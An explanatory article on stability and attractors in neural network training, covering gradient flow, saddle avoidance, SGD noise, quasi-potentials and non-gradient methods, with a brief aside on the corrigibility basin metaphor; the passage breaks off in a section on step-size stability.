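# Stability and attractor structure of neural network parameter landscapes

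## Training as movement through parameter space

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Each complete setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. The training error at each point defines a surface over this space, called the loss landscape, and training traces a path across it. Much of the theory of how networks learn concerns where these paths end and whether a network nudged away from its endpoint would return to it.

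Neural network researchers have borrowed the terms fixed point, stability, attractor and basin from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change over time according to a rule. The same terms now appear in arguments about AI safety, where people ask whether a model trained to behave well would still do so after someone retrains it. The terms have exact meanings in mathematics, though some have more than one.

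### Loss, gradient and step

Write θ for a complete setting of the weights and Φ(θ, x) for the network's output on input x. In the standard set-up, which Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) lay out in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, the training data consist of N pairs of an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. A function ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the answer, and the loss is its average:

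L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(Φ(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

A network with only two weights, one after the other, already shows most of what matters here. It computes f(x) = w1·w2·x. Give it a single training example, the input 1 with the answer 1, and let ℓ be half the squared error. Then

L = ½(w1·w2 − 1)²

and the parameter space is a plane, with the loss as a surface above it.

The gradient, ∇L, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

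θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η·∇L(θₙ)

The positive number η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step for a given slope. For the two-weight network the rule becomes

w1 → w1 + η·w2·(1 − w1·w2)
w2 → w2 + η·w1·(1 − w1·w2)

If training starts at w1 = 2, w2 = 0 with η = 0.1, the network initially outputs 0 for every input and the loss is 0.5. The first step leaves w1 unchanged and raises w2 to 0.2, reducing the loss to 0.18. The next step reaches (2.012, 0.32), with a loss of about 0.063. The update formula maps every point of the plane to a next point, and training applies this map repeatedly. Chemnitz and colleagues argue for studying the map across the whole parameter space, since its geometry determines what happens from every starting point.

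Computing the gradient over a large data set takes a lot of computation, so each step usually uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The map varies at random from step to step, and SGD may not stay at a point where the full loss is lowest. Suppose the two-weight network is trained on two contradictory examples, one pairing the input 1 with the answer 1 and the other with the answer 2. The average loss is lowest where w1·w2 = 1.5, but at that point a mini-batch of one example always pushes the product up or down. SGD stops completely only where the gradient of every mini-batch is zero, as it is when the network fits every example exactly.

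Theorists often remove the steps altogether. Let the learning rate shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows, and the jagged path becomes a smooth curve that obeys

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

This idealised process is called gradient flow. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove that exactly one such curve leaves each starting point and continues for all time if the loss has a lower bound and its gradient is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Networks with smooth activation functions meet the gradient condition under squared error. Along the curve, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it never rises. This is no longer guaranteed with the finite steps, random batches and other refinements of practical training.

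The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the local shape of the landscape. Where the gradient is zero, the loss curves upward along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative eigenvalues. A zero eigenvalue is not enough to determine whether the loss rises, falls or stays flat in that direction. For example, the loss x⁴/4 has a zero second derivative at x = 0, but 0 is its only minimum and gradient flow converges to it from every starting point.

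### Fixed points, stability and attractors

A fixed point is a state that the process does not change. For example, 0 is a fixed point of the map x → x/2. Under gradient descent, every point with zero gradient is a fixed point, whether it is a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle point.

A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if every neighbourhood U of the point contains a smaller neighbourhood V such that no path starting in V ever leaves U. Paths that start close enough therefore stay close, but they need not return to the point. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) gives the example of a motion in the plane that fixes every point on a sequence of concentric circles shrinking to the origin and pushes the points between circles slightly outward. No path can cross the next circle out, so the origin is Lyapunov stable, although it attracts no other point.

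A point is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and every path that starts in some neighbourhood of it converges to it. For example, 0 is asymptotically stable under the map x → x/2.

An attractor can be a whole set of states. The entry *Strange attractor* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines an attractor strictly, as a compact (closed and bounded) set that the process maps to itself and that is asymptotically stable. Milnor considered such definitions too narrow, because they can exclude the place where most paths go. His definition does not require stability. It requires a closed set A such that the starting points whose paths converge to A fill a positive volume, and no smaller closed set captures the same starting points, ignoring differences of zero volume. For example, on a circle with position given by an angle θ, the map θ → θ + 1 − cos θ moves every point forward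 except 0, which stays fixed. A point just past 0 moves away slowly, travels all the way round and approaches 0 from behind. Every path therefore converges to 0, so 0 is an attractor in Milnor's sense. It is not Lyapunov stable, because points that start just past it move far away before they return.

Milnor's weaker sense of "attractor" suits training well because training usually starts from random weights. Chemnitz and colleagues show that gradient descent has a positive probability of ending at a given isolated minimum if and only if that minimum is a Milnor attractor. This holds for any random initialization that assigns zero probability to exactly the sets with zero volume.

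The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a given process ends at a given attractor. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) contain a convenient example, the map x → x²(3 − 2x). Between 0 and 1, every start below ½ goes to 0, every start above ½ goes to 1, and ½ itself stays where it is. The basin belongs to the process as much as to the landscape: a different learning rate can give a different basin on the same loss surface. (Some authors use "basin" for a region of low loss, with no process in mind.)

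According to a footnote in the same lecture notes, a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word "attractor" because to them it implied some purposeful agency steering evolution. The mathematical term only describes where typical paths go. In training, each step depends on the gradient at the current weights, not on where a distant minimum lies.

### The two-weight network worked out

Under gradient flow the two update formulas become

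dw1/dt = w2·(1 − w1·w2)
dw2/dt = w1·(1 − w1·w2)

Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solve this system as the smallest example in a survey of linear networks, whose layers multiply by weights with no nonlinear step between them. Motion stops at the origin and wherever w1·w2 = 1, which is a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Every point on the hyperbola has zero loss and gives the same function, f(x) = x.

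At the origin, the loss is ½ and the Hessian has eigenvalues −1 and +1. The loss falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs, so the origin is a saddle point.

Adding the two flow equations gives

d(w1 + w2)/dt = (w1 + w2)·(1 − w1·w2)

If w1 + w2 starts at zero, it stays at zero; otherwise it keeps its initial sign. No path therefore crosses the line w1 + w2 = 0, and the half-planes on either side of it are the two basins. Paths that start where the sum is positive end on the positive curve, and paths that start where it is negative end on the negative curve. Paths that start exactly on the line run into the saddle, but the line has zero area, so a random start misses it with probability one.

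The flow also preserves a quantity. Multiply the first equation by w1 and the second by w2, and the right-hand sides become identical, so w1² − w2² never changes. Call its value c. (Wendin and Altafini describe the line w1 + w2 = 0 as the border between positive and negative c, which is a slip: c is the product of w1 + w2 and w1 − w2, so it changes sign across both diagonals.) Each path keeps to its own hyperbola of constant c, and on the positive side that hyperbola meets the curve of minima at a single point, given by

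w1² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)), w2 = 1/w1

A start at (2, 0) has c = 4 and ends near (2.06, 0.49). A start at (0.1, 0) has c = 0.01 and ends very near (1, 1). Both trained networks compute f(x) = x, so the starting point affects only the final weights. Gradient descent with finite steps preserves c only approximately, because each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − w1·w2)². In the two steps computed earlier, c falls from 4 to 3.96 and then to about 3.946.

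If a small perturbation moves the weights off the minimum at (2.06, 0.49), the flow returns them to the curve at the point that matches the new value of c, which is generally a neighbouring minimum. If the perturbation is along the curve, the weights stay where it puts them. Every minimum is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Correspondingly, the Hessian at a minimum has eigenvalues of zero along the curve and w1² + w2² across it. Wendin and Altafini point out that a minimum is asymptotically stable only if the weights are confined to a single hyperbola of constant c.

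A single minimum is not an attractor in Milnor's sense either, because the starting points that lead to it form a curve, and a curve has no area. The attractor is the whole curve of minima, but this curve runs off to infinity, and the encyclopaedia requires an attractor to be compact. Considering only starting points with c between, say, −10 and 10 fixes this. The flow never leaves that region, and the minima inside it on the positive side form a bounded arc that attracts every path on that side. Chemnitz and colleagues use a weaker definition of stability for individual points in continuous families of minima. They call a minimum stable if, for any stretch of the family around it, however small, a positive volume of starting points leads into that stretch. Under gradient flow, every minimum of the two-weight network is stable in this sense.

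Larger networks also have a continuum of minima. Chemnitz and colleagues cite a theorem for a network with D weights and q outputs, trained on N examples. It states that when D exceeds q·N, for almost every training set, the points of zero loss either do not exist or form a smooth surface of dimension D − q·N. The two-weight network has D = 2 and q = N = 1, so its points of zero loss form a curve. Linear networks of any depth also have conserved quantities, and Wendin and Altafini's simulated network of five layers and 198 weights has 84 of them.

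Doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves f unchanged, and this freedom to rescale matches the conservation of w1² − w2². But a network can have fewer independent conservation laws than independent continuous symmetries of this sort. Nguyen and Montúfar show that a linear network made of two 2-by-2 matrices has four such symmetries and only three such laws. Under Wendin and Altafini's assumptions, every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, but networks with nonlinear steps can have local minima that are not.

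### What moves

Writers on neural networks use "attractor" for at least four different processes, which are easiest to tell apart by what moves in each.

In training, the weights move. The curve of minima above is an attractor in this sense, which is the subject of everything that follows.

When a network processes an input, its weights stay fixed while its activations, the numbers its units pass on, change. Chemnitz and colleagues call the movement of the weights during training dynamics *of* the network, and the movement of the activations dynamics *on* the network. An ordinary layered network finishes after a set number of layers, so its activations have no long-term behavior. If a network feeds its activations back into itself, they can keep changing and approach an attractor. A Hopfield network, for instance, updates its units repeatedly until they settle into a stored pattern, which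 is the attractor.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on dialogues that several language models produced, representing each message as a point in a space of meaning so that each dialogue traces a path. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also judged the dialogues, including its own, and sorted them into six ordered phases. The last two phases make up the "spiritual bliss attractor", a drift into meditative and then purely symbolic language. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Staying there means only that the judge classified the rest of a finite dialogue in those phases, which is a looser standard than convergence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also applies the term "attractor" to conversations.

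Some discussions of AI safety describe the movement of a whole system as its developers repeatedly modify it. Paul Christiano proposed that corrigible systems, meaning those that accept and assist correction by their overseers, have a basin of attraction around them, because a roughly corrigible AI would help its developers make it more corrigible. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this metaphor and describes the underlying process as engineers testing a design, finding problems, working out their causes and devising fixes. Evidence about that process is needed to determine whether repeated modification does draw a system back toward corrigibility.

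A theorem about attractors holds for a particular space of states and a particular rule of motion, and these four cases share neither. The results for the two-weight network depend on a rule that always moves downhill on one function, and no such function is known for a conversation. The text of a conversation also keeps growing, so a summary of it, such as the phase labels, can settle, but the full transcript cannot. When developers revise a system, their decisions are part of the rule, and they may change their methods between revisions. The cases are linked because the weights fix the rule by which a conversation unfolds, so retraining can alter or remove an attractor in the text. But even with a proof that the weights return to a curve of minima after a disturbance, predicting where a conversation will end requires knowing how it varies along that curve.

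## When the loss works as a potential, and when it does not

A potential is a single function whose downhill direction gives the motion at every point. Gradient flow has one by construction, the loss itself, and the chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes along a path:

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −|∇L|²

The loss falls whenever the weights move, which rules out cycles, since returning to an earlier setting of the weights would require the loss to rise back to its earlier value. Integrating |∇L|² over time along the path gives the total drop in loss. If the loss has a lower bound, this drop is finite, so the size of the gradient cannot stay above a fixed positive value forever.

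For the two-weight network, |∇L|² equals 2(w1² + w2²)·L, and so

dL/dt = −2(w1² + w2²)·L

The sum w1² + w2² is always at least |c|, where c = w1² − w2² is the conserved quantity. On the path that starts at (2, 0), c = 4, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−8t), falling from 0.5 to below 0.0002 by time 1.

### From a falling loss to a resting place

Even if the loss keeps falling, the weights may not converge to a point. Mathematicians have constructed infinitely smooth functions with a circle of minima and, in the slope around it, a groove that spirals towards the circle with infinitely many turns. A path along the groove always runs downhill and stays in a bounded region, but it keeps going round the circle without converging to any point on it.

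Two conditions together exclude such cases. The path must stay bounded, so that it keeps returning close to at least one point, and near that point the loss must satisfy the Łojasiewicz inequality,

(L(θ) − L*)^α ≤ C·|∇L(θ)|, with ½ ≤ α < 1

where L* is the loss at the point and C is a constant. The inequality requires the slope to stay reasonably large until the loss is very close to L*. Combined with the descent identity, it gives

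d/dt (L − L*)^(1−α) ≤ −((1 − α)/C)·|∇L|

Under gradient flow the weights move at speed |∇L|, so integrating both sides of the inequality bounds the length of the remaining path by (C/(1 − α))·(L − L*)^(1−α), and a path of finite length has an endpoint. Łojasiewicz proved the inequality for all real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. The squared-error loss of a network with tanh or softplus units is real-analytic. The two-weight network satisfies the inequality near its curve of minima with α = ½, and this follows directly from the formula for |∇L|².

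The endpoint has zero gradient, but it could be a saddle. A saddle is strict if the Hessian there has at least one negative eigenvalue, as it does at the origin in the two-weight network. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step, has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle. If every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle (counting local maxima as strict saddles), then with probability one gradient descent converges to a local minimum or the loss goes to minus infinity.

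For example, suppose the loss is the quadratic saddle ½(a·x² − b·y²), with a and b positive. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and y by 1 + ηb, so any nonzero y grows, and gradient descent can converge to the saddle only if it starts with y exactly zero. For curved saddles, the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems gives a surface in place of the line y = 0. This surface has fewer dimensions than the whole space, so it has no volume. A small step makes the update map invertible, so the points that land on this surface after any number of steps also fill no volume.

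The theorem excludes saddles as limits but does not guarantee that the steps converge. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that form continuous families. It assumes that a limit exists and names the Łojasiewicz inequality as a standard way to prove this. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers other update rules, including mirror descent and block coordinate descent, which changes only some of the weights at a time. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) roughly doubles the permitted step size, provided the points where the update map degenerates have zero volume and include no saddles.

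The theorem covers only strict saddles. If the running example has a third weight, so that f(x) = w1·w2·w3·x, every second derivative of the loss at the origin is zero, and the origin is a saddle but not a strict one. The conservation laws still apply in this case. Gradient flow preserves w1² − w2² and w2² − w3², so only starts where all three weights have the same absolute value can reach the origin, and those starts lie on four lines in three-dimensional space. For linear networks with full weight matrices, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) uses the strict-saddle theorem to show that almost every suitable start leads to the best fit among product matrices of some rank, which need not be the best fit overall.

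Training that eventually avoids a saddle can still spend a long time near it. Near the origin of the two-weight network, w1 + w2 grows like e^t. If the sum starts at 0.001, escaping takes about 7 units of time, or about 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and the loss hardly changes during most of those steps.

Some lines of saddles contain segments that attract. Copying a hidden neuron and splitting its output weight a into γa and (1 − γ)a leaves the network's function unchanged for every γ. If the original network was at a critical point, so is every enlarged network on the line traced by varying γ. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks of one to five hidden neurons without bias terms and found that, depending on size, 10% to 30% of runs ended on segments of such lines made up of local minima. Outside these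 segments, a small push sent the weights to other minima. Adding bias terms removed almost all attracting segments.

### Minima at infinity

The convergence argument needs a bounded path, and the usual loss for classification can fail to provide one. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Take a classifier with a single weight w and one example, and let it give the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Then

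L = ln(1 + e^(−w)), dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)

The gradient is never zero. For large w, the weight grows like ln t while the loss falls like 1/t, so a weight starting at 0 reaches about 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million. The loss approaches zero, but the weight grows without bound, so the process has no compact attractor. The same happens in a deep network that classifies every training example correctly, because scaling up its last layer always lowers the loss further.

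Contradictory labels give the loss a minimum at finite weights. If nine out of ten identical inputs have one label and the tenth has the other, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the majority label is 0.9, which corresponds to a weight of ln 9, about 2.2. Weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, has the same effect on any data set.

Squared error does not guarantee a finite minimum either. Martinelli and colleagues found channels in the loss landscape along which the loss keeps falling, extremely slowly, while some weights go to infinity. Two hidden neurons with activation function σ produce such a channel. Give them the nearly equal input weights w + ε and w − ε, and the opposite output weights 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Their joint output on input x is

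(σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)) / (2ε)

which approaches x·σ′(wx) as ε shrinks. If this derivative fits the data better than any pair of ordinary neurons, training gains by making ε ever smaller and the output weights ever larger. In one four-parameter example, the best fit of all lies at infinity.

Training from ordinary random starting points entered these channels with substantial probability on every data set tested, and more often when the target function was rough. The final losses were similar to those at finite minima. Numerical solvers of gradient flow never converged in a channel, and they did not get 1/ε above a few hundred with reasonable computing budgets. Martinelli and colleagues therefore alternated between shrinking ε by a constant factor and letting the flow continue. The loss kept dropping, and the remaining parameters settled.

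In ordinary training, a channel looks like a flat minimum with finite weights. The slope along it shrinks in proportion to ε³, so progress soon becomes too small to notice. The curvature across the channel grows like 1/ε², and SGD stops near the entrance once its steps are too large for that curvature. A small weight penalty also stops it. A near-zero gradient and a flat direction are therefore weak evidence that the weights have reached a minimum. The experiments used small fully connected networks, and no one has yet measured how common channels are in large models.

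### Mini-batch noise and the effective potential

If D(θ) is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, each step of SGD with mini-batches of b examples adds a random displacement with covariance η²D/b. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the random displacement per unit of time has covariance ηD/b. A common approximation to SGD is the stochastic differential equation

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηD(θ)/b) dW

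where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Many runs of this equation form a cloud of points in parameter space. If the density ρ of the cloud stops changing, it is a stationary density, and −ln ρ then acts as a kind of potential, low where the weights spend most of their time.

With a single weight one can work this out exactly. Write T(θ) = ηD(θ)/(2b) for the noise level. The density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

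∂ρ/∂t = ∂/∂θ [ L′ρ + ∂(Tρ)/∂θ ]

The expression in brackets is the net flow of probability to the left. On a line with no flow in or out at the ends, it must vanish in the stationary state. Setting u = Tρ turns the condition into u′/u = −L′/T, with the solution

ρ = (1/T)·exp(−∫ L′/T dθ) = exp(−V), V = ∫ L′/T dθ + ln T

up to a constant factor. With constant noise, V is L/T plus a constant, so the loss keeps its role. With varying noise, V can have its lowest point elsewhere.

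Suppose two minima have the same depth and curvature, with a barrier of height 1 between them, and T is 0.2 on the left side of the barrier and 0.1 on the right. The density at the right-hand minimum is then (0.2/0.1)·e^(10−5), or about 300 times the density at the left-hand one. After allowing for the narrower distribution on the right, SGD spends about 210 times as long near the right-hand minimum, where there is less noise. Most of this factor comes from the integral, which depends on the noise along the slopes; the noise at the bottom enters only through ln T. If a minimum has little noise at the bottom but a lot on its slopes, SGD could therefore spend less time there than at the neighbouring minimum.

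The formula fails where T reaches zero, as it does at a minimum that fits every example exactly.

Noise can also favour some minima over others when gradient flow would stop at any of them. When the two-weight network trains on the contradictory labels 1 and 2, every point of the curve w1·w2 = 1.5 is stationary under gradient flow. With one example per step, each step multiplies c = w1² − w2² by 1 − η²r², where r is the label minus the output. On the curve r is always ½ or −½, so c keeps shrinking. With η = 0.1 it halves about every 280 steps, and the weights drift along the curve towards w1 = w2 ≈ 1.22 (or its mirror image with negative weights). The total variance of the gradient noise is ¼(w1² + w2²), which is smallest on the curve at these two points.

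### One density, many motions

With more than one weight, a stationary density no longer determines the motion. Take the bowl L = ½(x² + y²), add equal noise T in all directions, and add a rotation of strength ω:

dx = (−x − ωy) dt + √(2T) dW₁
dy = (−y + ωx) dt + √(2T) dW₂

For ω = 0 the stationary density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2T). The density is the same for every other ω, because the rotation carries probability around circles on which this density is constant, so as much flows into every region as out of it. An observer who records only where the weights spend their time therefore cannot tell these processes apart, although their paths differ. Without noise, the weights move straight to the centre when ω = 0 and spiral in otherwise. The drift with rotation does not come from any potential, because a field (F₁, F₂) is a gradient only if ∂F₁/∂y = ∂F₂/∂x, and here the two sides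 are −ω and ω. More generally, Ge and Qian (2018) state in *Landscapes of Non-gradient Dynamics Without Detailed Balance* that, for equal noise, the stationary flow of probability vanishes if and only if the drift is a gradient.

The average drift of SGD is a gradient, but its noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, which can also make probability circulate. For a quadratic bowl with Hessian H and constant noise covariance D, the circulation vanishes exactly when HD = DH, that is, when curvature and noise share the same principal directions. This condition fails, for example, when the bowl is steeper along one axis but the noise is strongest along the diagonal.

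Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, made the stronger claim that the most likely paths of SGD in deep networks are closed loops. They define a potential Φ from the logarithm of the stationary density and split the drift into a part that Φ generates and a remainder j. Their result assumes that the stochastic differential equation describes SGD, that a unique stationary density exists, and that j has zero divergence, which means it neither compresses nor expands volumes.

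Those assumptions do not imply closed loops. In four dimensions, a rotation at speed 1 in one plane combined with a rotation at speed √2 in another has zero divergence, and a path that rotates in both planes never closes. A flow with zero divergence also cannot have limit cycles in the usual sense, because a limit cycle attracts or repels all nearby paths and a flow that preserves volume can do neither. Their illustration, a double well in which the weights circle a saddle, also prescribes the drift directly, and that drift has a rotational part, so it is not the gradient of any loss.

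In three small image classifiers, the rank of the noise covariance matrix was between 0.3% and 2% of its size. Chaudhari and Soatto also followed a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, long-lasting correlations in the weights, quite unlike Brownian motion. But the frequency spectrum had no sharp peaks, and a network still drifting slowly in training would produce similar correlations. The evidence supports noise that is unequal across directions and suggests that the weights may circulate, but it does not establish that they move in loops.

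### Escape times and the quasi-potential

When the noise is weak, one can ask how much it costs to push the weights from a minimum to some other point. Large-deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events, assigns each path ψ a cost, its action. In the form that Freidlin and Wentzell developed, a random process follows ψ with a probability of roughly exp(−S/T), where for equal noise

S = ¼ ∫ |dψ/dt + ∇L|² dt

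A path that follows gradient flow costs nothing. The quasi-potential of a point is the lowest cost of reaching it from the minimum. Zhou and Li (2018), in *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor*, show what this gives for a single valley by rewriting the action as

S = ¼ ∫ |dψ/dt − ∇L|² dt + ∫ ∇L · dψ

The last integral is the increase in loss along the path. The other term is zero if the path follows +∇L, which is gradient flow in reverse, so the quasi-potential of a point is its loss minus the loss at the minimum.

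The typical time to escape over a barrier of height h at noise level T then grows like exp(h/T). For a barrier of height 1, a noise level of 0.1 gives a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Halving the learning rate halves T and raises the factor to e^20, nearly 500 million. SGD can therefore stay in one valley for an entire training run, even though the weights would eventually leave. Zhou and Li separate these two time scales by the order in which they take limits. The weights stay in a single valley if the noise goes to zero before the time goes to infinity, but move between all the valleys if the time limit is taken first.

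When noise is unequal across directions, the action weights each direction by the inverse of the noise covariance, so the same push adds more to the action in directions with less noise. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to SGD. In its examples, unequal noise sped up escape from a valley, and with two valleys it produced a quasi-potential shaped differently from the loss. SGD can then favour a minimum that is not the deepest. The analysis requires noise in every direction, which is hard to reconcile with the low-rank noise covariances that Chaudhari and Soatto measured.

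These results are for the stochastic differential equation and do not automatically carry over to SGD itself. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) explain why in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* As η shrinks, the equation tracks SGD closely over any fixed length of time. But the time the equation needs to reach its stationary density grows exponentially in 1/η, so the error can build up before then. They therefore analyze the discrete steps directly.

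Their method treats each connected set of critical points as a node in a network and assigns every ordered pair of nodes the difficulty of the easiest transition from the first to the second. The energy E of a node is the lowest total difficulty of a tree of transitions that leads from all other nodes to it. With two minima A and B, the energy of A is essentially the difficulty of getting from B to A. In the long run, SGD visits the neighbourhood of a node with a frequency of about exp(−E/η), up to a common factor, and it visits every saddle or maximum exponentially less often than some minimum. For equal Gaussian noise of variance σ², E is 2L/σ² plus a constant, so SGD visits the deepest minimum most often. With σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, it visits a minimum about 22,000 times more often than one whose loss is 0.05 higher. With other kinds of noise, a different minimum can have the lowest energy.

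Azizian and colleagues assume that the loss grows without limit in every direction and that the noise never vanishes in any direction. The two-weight network violates the first assumption because its loss stays at zero along the hyperbola. Cross-entropy without weight decay also violates it when the network can fit every label. Any network with more weights than training examples violates the second assumption, because the gradients of N examples can vary around their mean in at most N − 1 independent directions.

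A long-run distribution also matters only if the run lasts long enough to approach it. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses the same methods to estimate how long SGD needs to reach a global minimum, based on the obstacles that are hardest to cross on the way.

### Training that descends no fixed function

Many training methods do not follow the gradient of any fixed function of the weights, even on average. They may still have a Lyapunov function, a weaker substitute that never rises along a path. Ge and Qian show that the quasi-potential is such a function for a wide class of noisy systems, including some that cycle. It is constant along a stable cycle and higher nearby, so it can be used to show that the cycle is attracting, but not to describe the motion along it. The quasi-potential is hard to compute, however, and Zhou and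 Li note that solving for the stationary density on a grid becomes computationally impractical at about four dimensions. For training methods, one looks instead for a Lyapunov function that fits the particular update rule.

**Momentum** gives the weights inertia. In continuous time,

dθ/dt = v, dv/dt = −γv − ∇L

where v is the velocity and γ the friction. The loss can now rise, as the height of a ball does when it rolls up the far side of a valley. The total energy E = L + ½|v|² replaces it, since dE/dt = −γ|v|². Cycles remain impossible, but the state now includes the velocity, and basins change with it. Start the two-weight network at rest at (2, 2). The loss is 4.5, and the saddle at the origin is at only 0.5. With weak friction the weights roll straight over the saddle to the side where both are negative, a crossing that gradient flow never makes.

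**Adam**, a widely used optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the divisors were fixed positive numbers, the update would be −P∇L with a positive diagonal matrix P. The loss would still fall, at the rate ∇L·P∇L, though not by steepest descent. When gradients are noisy and the averages have short memory, the loss can rise instead. In the limit of no memory, Adam moves each weight by a fixed amount against the sign of the latest gradient. If two thirds of the mini-batches give a gradient of 1 and one third give −4, the mean is −⅔, so the weight should increase. Adam decreases it two times out of three, and the loss rises on average. A long memory for the squared gradient makes the divisor nearly constant and removes the problem in this example. In general, one has to include the running averages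 in the state along with the weights and look for a Lyapunov function of all of them.

**Games between networks** arise when one network minimises a quantity that another maximises, as when a generator of images trains against a detector of fakes. The simplest case has one weight on each side and the payoff x·y:

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

Suppose one player adjusts x to minimise xy while the other adjusts y to maximise it. Each player follows its own gradient, but together they rotate around the equilibrium at the origin, keeping x² + y² constant. With finite steps of size η, each simultaneous update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the weights spiral outwards. Adding a decay term to each player's update, −λx and −λy, makes x² + y² fall in continuous time. A distance to the equilibrium can then replace the potential, provided it can be shown to shrink.

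**Policy-gradient methods** train an agent by making rewarded actions more likely. Designers often discount a reward that comes k steps later by a factor γ^k, with γ below 1. The true gradient of the discounted total also weights the update made at time t by γ^t, and many implementations drop this outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their two-parameter example the agent must choose correctly twice to earn a reward of 1, and it does so with probabilities σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is now the sigmoid function. The expected update is

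F₁ = γ·σ′(θ₁)·σ(θ₂), F₂ = σ(θ₁)·σ′(θ₂)

The cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ whenever γ < 1. This mismatch alone does little harm. The update is the gradient of the undiscounted return σ(θ₁)·σ(θ₂) with its first component scaled down by γ, so the undiscounted return still rises along the path.

A second example has a worse outcome. A single parameter sets the probability p of one action in every state, and γ = 0. Always taking that action maximizes both the immediate and the total reward. However, the two states that matter contribute 2p(1 − p) and −4p(1 − p) to the update, so p falls towards zero and the total reward approaches −99, although +99 is achievable. Every smooth update of a single parameter has a potential, but the potential the agent climbs here is −2p, which increases as the agent takes the best action less often.

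All eight policy-gradient algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed omit the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers mentions this. In an October 2026 revision, they stress that the theorem covers only updates averaged over whole episodes under the current policy. An algorithm such as PPO may still follow a true gradient of its surrogate objective while a batch of data stays fixed. The discrepancy disappears when γ = 1 or when an episode has only one step. An algorithm can also converge without a potential. Temporal-difference learning, which predicts future rewards from its own later predictions, is generally not gradient descent, but with linear predictors and standard assumptions it still converges to a unique fixed point, which takes the role of the minimum. With nonlinear predictors such as neural networks, it can diverge.

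Training on self-generated data makes the loss depend on the current weights. Write ℓ(θ; φ) for the loss of a model with weights θ on data from a model with weights φ. Each step descends the gradient in θ with φ fixed, then sets φ to the new θ. Suppose ℓ(θ; φ) = ½|θ − Aφ|², where the matrix A represents any change to the model's outputs before they return as training data. The weights then follow dθ/dt = −(θ − Aθ), and the right-hand side is the gradient of a potential only if A is symmetric. Even without symmetry, the weights converge to zero if A shrinks every vector by at least some fixed factor, because their distance from zero keeps falling.

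When a model imitates its own unfiltered samples, nothing pulls it in any direction on average, so it moves only through sampling error. For example, the model could be a coin with probability p of heads, refitted each round to n of its own tosses. The expected value of p never changes, but the expected value of p(1 − p), which measures the variety of the outputs, is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With 100 tosses it halves in about 69 rounds, and eventually the coin always lands on the same side. Mixing in a fixed fraction q of tosses from a real coin with probability p* pulls p toward p*. Each round multiplies the expected gap between them by 1 − q, while the finite samples keep p fluctuating around p*.

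## Which minima are stable under finite training steps

Gradient flow can converge to any minimum of the two-weight network, however steep the valley around it. Gradient descent cannot converge to some steep minima, because its finite steps can cross the valley floor and land higher up on the opposite side.

### The 2/η condition

Close to a minimum θ*, the gradient is approximately H·(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian at the minimum. Write e for the error θ − θ*. One step of gradient descent then gives

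e → (I − ηH)·e

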